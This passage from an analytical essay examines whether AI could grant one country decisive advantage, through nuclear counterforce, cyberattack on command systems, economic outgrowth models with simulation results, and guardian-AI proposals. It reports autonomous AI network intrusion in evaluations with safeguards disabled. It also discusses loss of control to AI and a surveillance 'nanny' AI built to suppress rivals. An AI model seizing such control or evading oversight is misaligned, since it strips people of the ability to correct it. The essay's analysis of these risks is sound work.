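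AI could simulate millions of attacks, but any mistake in the attacker's beliefs about the rival would affect every simulation. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a claim that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and be certain enough to act on it.

### Finding the weapons

Silos are the easiest targets because they do not move. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that better American weapons were ending the age of mutual assured destruction. Pimpale cites their 2017 finding that missiles had become much more accurate than in the Cold War and might eventually miss by only a few metres. An accurate missile can destroy a silo with a much smaller warhead and produce little or no fallout. Pimpale estimates that a counterforce attack might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which could make leaders less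 reluctant to order one.

Lieber and Press made a strong case before modern AI existed, but the threatened countries have since adapted. Since 2006, China has tripled its arsenal from roughly 200 warheads and dug more than 300 new silos, probably in part because it feared a disarming strike.

Missile submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and the oceans are noisy. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

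AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals from many sensors, including sonar, detectors that pick up the magnetic effect of a steel hull, and satellite radar that looks for faint wakes on the surface. Pimpale imagines many radar satellites, supported by others that scan the sea with lasers. He says some lasers could detect submarines down to 200 metres, but the airborne lasers that surveyors use to map the seabed usually reach only several tens of metres, even in clear water. He accepts that satellites would detect a submarine only intermittently. Following it continuously would take underwater drones.

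Winter-Levy doubts that drones could cover enough of the ocean, because most have little endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances. But an attacker might not need to search the whole ocean. China has only a handful of missile submarines, and a drone could try to follow each one from port. China could respond by protecting its submarines close to home, where its own sensors, ships and aircraft would threaten the drones. The United States has open ocean on both sides, but the Modern War Institute notes that Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of long-range underwater drones to track American submarines through narrow waters.

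A defender can cheaply confuse a search for its submarines by jamming sensors, playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, or using drones that sound like submarines but cost much less. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years.

The Cold War shows that submarines can be vulnerable for a time. Between the 1960s and 1980s, the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Its tracking was never good enough for a splendid first strike, and the Soviet Union eventually built quieter submarines.

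Russia and China carry some of their missiles on mobile launchers, large trucks which they can hide under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting. AI is well suited to finding these launchers because it can search more satellite images and intercepted signals than human analysts can. An attacker would not need a launcher's exact position, since it could bombard a small area.

The size of that area depends on how long the attack takes to arrive. A truck driving at 60 km/h can travel 30 kilometres during the half-hour flight of a long-range missile, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the missile arrives in ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 310 square kilometres. Trucks mostly stay on roads, so the true areas are smaller, but faster missiles and more frequent satellite passes would both help the attacker by reducing the time a truck has to move after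 it is last seen.

It also shows why simple countermeasures work so well, since doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area of the circle. 80,000 Hours discusses other measures from a study by Thomas MacDonald, such as covering roads with netting and building decoy trucks. With nine decoys for every real launcher, an attacker that could not tell them apart would need ten times as many weapons. None of these measures requires the defender to have an AI as good as the attacker's.

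### Shooting down what is left

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. If the strike missed 1% of the rival's weapons and the defence missed 10% of those, only 0.1% would get through. If the rival had 200 weapons, each with an independent chance of getting through, the defence would raise the chance that none would get through from 13% to 82%.

Aschenbrenner takes encouragement from Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. But Iran did not use nuclear weapons, many of the drones took hours to arrive, and Israel is a small country. At the same interception rate, about three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through.

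Long-range missiles fly at around 20 times the speed of sound and reach other continents in about half an hour. They can also release decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defense system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could end the attacker's cost advantage by making weapons cheaper. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. That would be a hundredfold drop, but he forecasts only a tenfold drop by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. Decoys would still be cheaper than either.

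Even a tenfold fall in costs seems optimistic on Pimpale's own figures, which come from two American rocket companies. They spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22% on administration. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching the rockets by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale answers that production includes a lot of office work, and that many components are expensive mainly because of research and testing. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

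Even a perfect missile shield would stop only missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead thousands of miles. A desperate government could also smuggle nuclear bombs into an enemy's ports before a war.

### Attacking the command system

AI has already changed cyberattack more than any other route. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. The network had stronger security than earlier tests and no deliberately planted weaknesses. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke into it. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, poorly defended network.

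GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions helped the model, because the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave it a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to reassess their defences now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

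This is an impressive result against a company network, but disabling a nuclear force would be much harder. The US nuclear command system alone consists of 150 to 250 separate systems, depending on the count, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some use different software or little digital technology, and skilled people watch them constantly. An attacker would have to get into enough of them without anyone noticing, stay there for months, and then disable them all within minutes.

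Twelve successes in 12 attempts are also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, which would be far too high for an attack that can happen only once. The models do fail on harder targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, more than twice its predecessor's share, but none of the "Elite" ones.

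Winter-Levy nonetheless considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess from outside. An attack might only delay retaliation, but even a short delay could give the attacker time to hit launchers before they fired. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack an early-warning system outright but thinks AI might find weaknesses that made its operators hesitate. Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix those weaknesses first. An attack that stopped the leadership from communicating might also lead a British submarine commander to open the letter of last resort, which contains the prime minister's instructions for what to do if the government has been destroyed.

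### Drones in large numbers

Small autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces without a nuclear explosion. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack bombers at several Russian airfields, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around 10. Russia had long said that it might respond to an attack on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons, but it did not do so.

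The raid shows that cheap drones can reach part of a nuclear arsenal. But the bombers were parked in the open, the operation took about a year and a half to prepare, and Russia kept its submarines, silos and mobile launchers. A small drone can't break open a silo or follow a submarine across an ocean. It would be more useful for finding mobile launchers, damaging antennas or killing the people who give the orders.

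Using more drones also makes the attack harder to keep secret. If an attacker hid a million drones in the rival's territory and each had a one in a million chance of discovery, there would be a 63% chance that somebody found at least one. With a billion drones, discovery would be almost certain. A single captured drone could lead the rival to disperse its launchers and search for the others.

### How fast the rival can respond

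Most of these arguments assume that the rival has time to respond, which a very fast takeoff might not allow. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research into undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 new Columbia-class submarines. The technology for finding them would already be fifty years beyond what their designers expected at the end of the submarines' lives.

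Building weapons takes much longer than designing them, as it did in the Manhattan Project, and a rival can see an attacker launch satellites or place sensors across the sea. Better analysis is harder to detect. If an attacker used a new AI model to find submarines in data it had already collected, the rival might not know that anything had changed. This seems the most dangerous possibility, because even a lead of a few months could then matter. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could create such an opportunity, but he expects governments to take much longer to trust a new method, change their war plans and rehearse an attack than to run the analysis.

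The threatened country could also prepare before it knew exactly what the threat was. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that the United States cannot rely on modifying its existing weapons fast enough, because even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They suggest preparing many different ways to strike back, including some that the country has developed but chosen not to deploy, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once. They think constant innovation could probably always preserve the ability to retaliate, but acknowledge that it might start an arms race.

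### The danger of a suspected ability

A country that merely suspects a rival of planning a disarming strike may take precautions that make such a strike harder but an accident more likely. It might build more warheads, move its launchers onto the roads, let junior officers fire without orders from the capital, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack.

Sensors can be wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have used many more. A commander who believed that a rival could use AI to destroy his country's weapons within ten minutes would have less time for such reasoning. Governments might respond by handing more of the decision to machines. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the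 Nuclear Balance of Terror*, nuclear powers have not even agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means.

Uncertainty can also make an attack less likely. The Modern War Institute expects AI to improve camouflage and deception as well as detection, which would make a potential attacker less sure of what it had found. But the same uncertainty could frighten the weaker side into building more weapons, or into sabotaging the stronger side's AI while it still can.

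### Coercion without war

The leader might not need to attack its rivals. If they believed it could disarm them, it could win disputes by threatening to do so. Pimpale thinks this would give it enormous leverage, even if it never used a nuclear weapon.

Winter-Levy doubts that it could. He argues that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will accept more risk. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but they have not been able to make it give up anything it considers vital. A country facing conquest or the overthrow of its government would care more than almost anyone threatening it, so even a small chance of retaliation could protect it.

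To change this, the leader would have to convince the rival that it had almost no chance of retaliating, which would be difficult without revealing how the leader planned to attack. The leader could prove that it was tracking the rival's submarines by publishing their positions, but the rival would then move them and look for the flaw that had exposed them. Similarly, if the leader revealed a cyberweapon, the rival could repair the weakness it exploited. Missile defence is easier to demonstrate, since the leader can test interceptors in public without making them useless. But it is among the slowest and most visible capabilities to build, so the rival would have years to add missiles, decoys and other ways of delivering a bomb.

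## Could faster economic growth be decisive without a war?

A country might not need to disarm its rivals if its economy grew far enough ahead of theirs. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a country that came to produce more than 99% of the world's output might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the argument speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop such a country.

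Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share today, and AI lets its economy grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world's grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's then rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. That ratio starts at one third, so the country overtakes the rest of the world combined after 4.7 years. It produces 77% of the world's output after ten years and 97% after twenty.

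The example depends on an extraordinary growth rate of 30% a year. Davidson's earlier report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, calls world growth above that rate "explosive", and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* is more conservative. In simulations of 2025 to 2045, RAND found that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If the country in the example grew by 6.8% a year instead, it would need about thirty years to pass the rest of the world, which would give others plenty of time to adopt AI too.

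The best-known precedent is the "Great Divergence", in which industrialising countries grew faster than the rest. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, Britain's income per person rose from about 5 times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times today, so even the Industrial Revolution took two centuries to widen the gap fivefold.

### Growth that speeds up

In the example, the leader grows faster because only it has powerful AI. Davidson argues that it could pull away even from countries with the same technology if its economy was already larger. At present, extra output does little to increase the number of workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which increases output further. Growth then keeps accelerating, and larger economies grow faster than smaller ones.

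Davidson illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and 6% annual growth, and the rest of the world starts with 40% and 4%. The leader's share rises to 69% after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 98% after sixteen and a half. A couple of months later, the formula gives the leader infinite output, so real growth would have to fall below the formula's rate before then. But Davidson thinks both labour and infrastructure might double in weeks with the best possible technology.

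The formula treats each economy as self-contained. But countries that trade share the benefits of size, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. If the United States had 25% of world output and refused to trade, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing everyone else, the leader therefore needs more than half of world output before this process starts.

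The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could also do so alone through an early lead in AI, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%, close to the 70% Davidson suggests. However, Britain started from a much smaller share, and its success did not depend on outproducing every other country combined.

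### Trade and copying

Hanson objected to stories about a self-sufficient nanotechnology power because no country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about nineteen months. It could also get better terms of trade by threatening to leave.

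This assumes that every country loses the same proportion. A country that lost access to chip-making machines might suffer far more than one that lost access to a chatbot, so the leader could drop below half while it was trying to increase its lead.

Davidson finds the objection about copying more convincing. Japan, South Korea and China all grew quickly by adopting technologies that others had invented. Even if the United States led in AI, most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would still be elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell AI to German manufacturers, for example, and the AI would show German workers how to build better robots in their own factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.

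American policy, however, currently favors exporting AI technology. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a plan for "global dominance through technology exports". The Trump administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China. Two analysts featured in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) think this decision threatens a key American advantage. Exports may make other countries depend on American technology, but they also make those countries more productive. The United States did something similar after the Second World War, when it produced perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods and then helped Western Europe and Japan rebuild because it wanted strong allies.

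An online commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets will leak much less once AIs do the research, because no human will know them. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. That may be right about secrets inside a data centre, but foreign buyers could still take apart exported robots or phones to learn how they work.

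Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on chip exports to exclude authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc might worry that they could be excluded later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government can stop parts of its economy from breaking away.

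Even a leader that succeeded might not stay ahead, because followers would catch up once technology reached its limits. The leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space while still ahead. These far exceed the resources on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A country that held 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system's resources would have made its lead permanent. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could take nearly everything, because that depends on whether the first to arrive could keep others out.

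Davidson also considers whether a single company could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth. The company would need more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, capital might double in about a year, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later note, he says that faster doubling is more plausible if AI improves greatly before the company starts to build.

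### A model of two blocs

A leader pulls away when its advantages grow faster than others can copy them. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models when this happens. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an economic lead that reinforces itself until a rival can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or groups of countries. It tracks gaps between them in four things:

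- technology quality (*x*), meaning how productive each worker or AI is;
- deployment (*z*), meaning how widely the economy uses AI;
- hardware (*h*), such as chips and data centres;
- other capital per person (*κ*), such as factories.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means a twofold lead and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead. Doubling a gap squares the ratio. By Epoch's figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which is a hardware gap of about 1.9.

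The gap in income per person combines the others:

Δ*y* = *α*Δ*κ* + (1 − *α*)(Δ*x* + Δ*z*)

Here *α* is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Three more equations give the yearly change in the technology, deployment and hardware gaps:

- Technology: Δ*x*′ = *φ* + *λx*Δ*x* + *β* × min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)
- Deployment: Δ*z*′ = *ξ* + *ρ*Δ*x* + *λz*Δ*z* − *τ* × max(Δ*z* − Δ*h*, 0)
- Hardware: Δ*h*′ = *ψ* + *μ*Δ*y* + *λh*Δ*h*

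The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* represent the leader's head start, which begins to fade after 3 to 24 months. The three *λ* terms describe how each gap changes by itself, and are normally negative because followers copy technology, adopt AI and build their own data centres. For instance, a value of −0.14 halves a gap every five years.

The remaining terms link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it more widely (*β*), and better AI encourages wider use (*ρ*). Higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*). If deployment gets ahead of hardware, *τ* slows deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

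Sytsma considers two cases, in which other capital adjusts quickly or slowly. If it adjusts quickly, the leader immediately builds all the factories its better technology can use. The income gap is then Δ*x* + Δ*z*, as long as hardware is plentiful. If it adjusts slowly, a combined tenfold lead in technology and deployment makes the leader only about five times as rich at first, and the income gap approaches tenfold as the leader builds more factories. Slow investment gives the follower more time, but it cannot close the gap while technology and deployment keep widening it.

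### When a lead feeds on itself

If hardware is plentiful, wider use and better technology can reinforce each other in what Sytsma calls a development flywheel. Provided that both gaps would shrink if left alone, they widen when

*βρ* > *λxλz*

Suppose *λx* is −0.15 and *λz* is −0.20, so their product is 0.03. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows. If they are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears.

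A lead can meet the condition and still grow slowly. With feedbacks of 0.2, the gaps eventually grow by about 2.7% a year and take 26 years to double. Sytsma also gives an example that meets the condition with feedbacks of 0.9 and self-correcting rates of −0.2, in which the gaps would double every year if hardware never ran short. Of these two cases, only the second would frighten a rival's government.

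If *λx* is positive, better technology directly helps the leader extend its technological lead. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. The right-hand side of the condition is then negative, so the lead grows no matter how weak the other feedbacks are.

A shortage of hardware might seem to protect the follower, since it limits how much AI the leader can use. But a richer leader can buy more hardware, learn from using it, and become richer still. When other capital adjusts quickly, this loop widens the gap if

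*βμ* > *λx*(*λh* + *μ*)

*μ* corresponds roughly to the share of income a bloc puts into additional AI infrastructure each year. With *λx* = −0.15 and *λh* = −0.20, the gap widens when *β* is above 0.15 if *μ* is 0.1, a level Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation. If *μ* is 0.05, *β* has to exceed 0.45. If *μ* is 0.003, slightly below the share of world output that went into cloud infrastructure in late 2025, *β* would have to be almost 10, but the highest value Sytsma considers is 1. Even if learning from use is as strong as the model allows, the hardware loop widens the gap at these rates only if spending is at least 2.6% of income a year.

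### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years, and there were 500 runs for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital adjustment. Sytsma counted how many runs ended with the leader at least 100 times as rich as the follower.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
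|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Quickly | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slowly | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Quickly | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slowly | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Just over half of the runs (2,024) reached a hundredfold gap. A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

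If two blocs start with equal incomes, one must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other to be a hundred times richer after 20 years. If it then invested a tenth of its income in hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware every year. But Sytsma also counts the runs in the middle column as decisive economic advantages, because their gaps were still growing. The leader in those runs was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, which is hard to call decisive.

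Technology improved itself (a positive *λx*) in 1,942 of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96%, and these runs took about ten years on average to get there. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the other runs and the development flywheel for only two, and these gaps generally took longer to emerge. The flywheel rarely produces a hundredfold gap alone because wider use soon runs into a shortage of hardware, after which the leader's ability to pay for more hardware matters most.

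These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *λx* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws were positive. With the ranges used for the other numbers, every positive value makes the gap widen, so the range chosen for *λx* determined the direction of most runs.

Sytsma gets the upper limit of 0.50 by multiplying several guesses. Software progress currently runs at about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms, and automated research might make it four times as fast, adding three times the present rate. Half of that progress might matter to the wider economy, and the leader might keep a quarter of the extra speed. Multiplying these gives 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5. If the leader kept only an eighth, the limit would be about 0.26.

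Sytsma acknowledges that no evidence supports the ranges for *β* and *ρ*, which both run from 0 to 1. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs probably had a negative *λx*, meaning that technology gaps shrink by themselves, and 82 of those runs reached a hundredfold gap. So someone who is sure that *λx* is negative, but accepts every other range, should expect a hundredfold gap in about one run in twenty instead of one in two.

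METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic doesn't show whether *λx* is positive, because that depends on whether the leader speeds up more than its followers.

### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma takes the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tests what would have happened if the follower had acted when the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research, access to hardware and reinvestment all at once. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to stop the leader's AI from spreading to other markets, for instance through technical standards and restrictions on government purchases. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

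| Cause of the gap | Policy | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving technology | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Self-improving technology | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Hardware loop or flywheel | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Hardware loop or flywheel | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

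When medium-strength denial failed, it still delayed the hundredfold gap by about a year if technology was improving itself and by about five years otherwise. Acting earlier helps, especially against self-improving technology. In that case, strong denial works in about a quarter of runs if the follower starts early enough. Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength.

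That conclusion seems too general. Against the hardware loop, strong denial works three times as often as weak denial, and Sytsma finds that it works almost equally well across the earlier starting points. The exact percentages are also uncertain because this group has only about 80 runs.

The policies do poorly against self-improving technology partly because they are mild. Medium-strength denial lowers *λx* by 0.04, so *λx* becomes negative only if it started between 0 and 0.04, which is 8% of the positive range. A policy that lowered *λx* by 0.3 would do much better in the model, but nobody knows whether such a policy exists.

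It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would deny the leader anything. The poorer country would have to control something the leader could not quickly replace. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who studies economic coercion, argues in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that the United States is no longer the only power with such chokepoints. China's hold on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, has already forced American officials to take notice. Similarly, CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* expects some countries that gain little from AI overall to keep considerable leverage because they dominate an input that AI needs.

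### What the model assumes

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task, including physical work. Any tasks that still need people would limit how much a country gains from adding more AI. A bloc with excellent AI engineers but few robots might still have to wait for human electricians to wire its data centres. Sytsma also models AI as a partial substitute for labour and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible, though its timing and size change. Partial substitution does not consistently favour the leader or the follower. When both use little AI, extra AI adds less to output than it would under full substitution, but the difference shrinks as AI takes over most of the labour.

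The treatment of trade matters more for a comparison with Davidson's argument. The two blocs in the model do not trade goods or AI services. The follower copies at a fixed rate, whether the leader is 10% or a hundred times ahead. In reality, a follower has more to copy when it is further behind, and Sytsma notes that allowing for this could turn an endlessly growing gap into a very large but finite one. The German factories in Davidson's example would also share in the leader's growth, which the model cannot directly represent.

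Sytsma also assumes that the AI works reliably and stays under its owners' control. If that assumption is wrong, the bloc that deployed AI most widely would also be the most exposed to a failure. The leading bloc could pause to make its AI safer, but it would give up some of its head start. If it didn't pause, it might lose control of its economy or government to the AI.

### When does wealth become power?

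A decisive economic advantage falls short of a decisive strategic advantage because a rich country may still be unable to make others obey. Sytsma says the model does not show that the leader could coerce anyone. Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines how a country could turn AGI into power in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The country would have to use AGI for specific, valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them at a lower cost than the alternatives. Stokes thinks this could sometimes prove unworkable.

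CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster growth and greater productive capacity;
- control over what people around the world read and see;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- political effects that follow from the rest.

Davidson and Sytsma deal mainly with growth, but any of the other factors could strengthen or cancel its effects. A country could double its output and still lose influence if mass unemployment brought down its government. Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The head start in Sytsma's model fits the third phase. Stokes warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it, and then neither government would know how long a lead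 would last.

The most obvious way to turn wealth into power is to buy weapons. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs ten times as much as the missile it stops, so the attacker has the advantage when both countries are equally rich. If the defender is a hundred times as rich and both spend the same share of their income on these weapons, it can afford ten interceptors for every enemy missile, even if AI never makes interceptors cheaper. The poorer country could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering a bomb, but these would have to be at least a hundred times cheaper than the defences against them, and it would have to keep finding new ones.

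A rich country can also threaten to withhold trade. This threat works best on countries that depend on its AI, chips or medicines, so it conflicts with Davidson's method of outgrowing the world, which is to refuse to trade with rivals. A leader that did this would have little left to withhold from them. Selling to them freely would give it more leverage but a smaller lead.

The rival might also collapse from within. The Soviet Union lost its empire and then dissolved in 1991, partly because its economy was stagnating. It had not been defeated militarily and still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. People in a country that had fallen a hundred times behind would have a much stronger reason to demand change or leave than Soviet citizens had. But the leader could not count on a collapse or control its timing, and Russia kept its nuclear weapons and its independence after the Soviet collapse.

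A determined government may need very little wealth to hold out. North Korea has not given in, even though the thousandfold gap between it and its opponents is ten times Sytsma's threshold. A country can also fall behind without becoming poorer. In the example of 30% against 3% growth, the leader produces 99% of the world's output after about 24 years, but everyone else's output has doubled by then, so a country that could afford 600 warheads at the start could still afford them.

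Growth alone probably wouldn't give the leader power over a nuclear-armed rival that refused to yield, unless it continued until the leader could afford a defence that the rival couldn't get past. Until then, the leader might own almost everything outside the rival's borders, including the resources of the solar system, and still be unable to shut down a laboratory in the rival's territory.

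## Could a limited AI secure the advantage and stop more dangerous AI?

A country that outgrows the rest of the world but cannot shut down a rival's laboratory is still exposed to whatever that laboratory builds. Some people who fear that AI will destroy humanity have proposed building a limited AI to stop every dangerous AI project in the world. Its makers would keep it too weak or too restricted to become a danger itself.

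The motive for stopping more dangerous AI, as Dewey describes it, is that humanity's chance of survival keeps falling as long as risky AI projects continue. If each project carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of survival is 82% after ten projects, 36% after fifty and 13% after a hundred.

On these numbers, it could be rational to build a very risky guardian. An AI that prevented forty projects would be worth building if its chance of causing a catastrophe was below 55%, because forty projects together carry that much risk. If it prevented only ten, the limit would be 18%. The case for building one therefore depends on how many dangerous projects are coming and on their risks being independent. If every project uses much the same methods, one safe result is evidence that the next will be safe too, and fifty projects may not be much more dangerous than one.

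Postponing the projects improves the final chance of survival only if people use the time to make AI safer. If the guardian holds the projects back for a century and each then goes ahead with the same 2% risk, that chance does not change. Cutting the risk per project to 0.1% would raise the chance of surviving fifty projects from 36% to 95%.

### Goertzel's AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants an AI guardian that looks after humanity until humanity matures, and then leaves. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI connected to surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent any technology that threatened its work and help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.

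Goertzel would program the nanny with strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel chose 200 years for convenience, and says people could restart the nanny if they still didn't know how to build a safe superintelligence.

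Either one group would install the nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would install it together. Goertzel thinks an open, international and democratic project would make it less likely that the developers secretly programmed the nanny to obey only them. He adds that developers have their own reason to avoid such an override, because anyone who suspected it existed might torture them for the password.

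He calls both the idea and government odious, but thinks both may be necessary. In his view nobody can stop technology from advancing, and small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it. He also thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that keeps its good intentions while making itself vastly more intelligent.

That last claim is plausible, but the nanny would be a powerful system. Goertzel calls it mildly superhuman, then suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. That is superintelligence by most definitions, so its builders would already have to solve much of the problem that the nanny is supposed to give them time to solve. The handover is also awkward, because the nanny has to spend up to two centuries suppressing anything that could overpower it and then let somebody build its successor. Goertzel also considers what would happen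 if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny took charge, but he offers no remedy.

### Turchin's narrow AI nanny

Alexey Turchin thinks Goertzel's AI nanny would be too intelligent to control. In 2018 he described a version that uses only narrow AI, systems that outperform people at particular tasks but lack general intelligence. Their power would come from large amounts of data and the organisation using them.

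That organisation would probably be an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, such as the American NSA or its Chinese equivalent. Such an agency already has secret data, sensors and plenty of money, and it can learn from published research without publishing its own. It would use separate systems to plan a nuclear war, locate enemy weapons, plant malware in command networks and manufacture cheaper drones and missiles. Turchin expects it would need several of these advantages at once.

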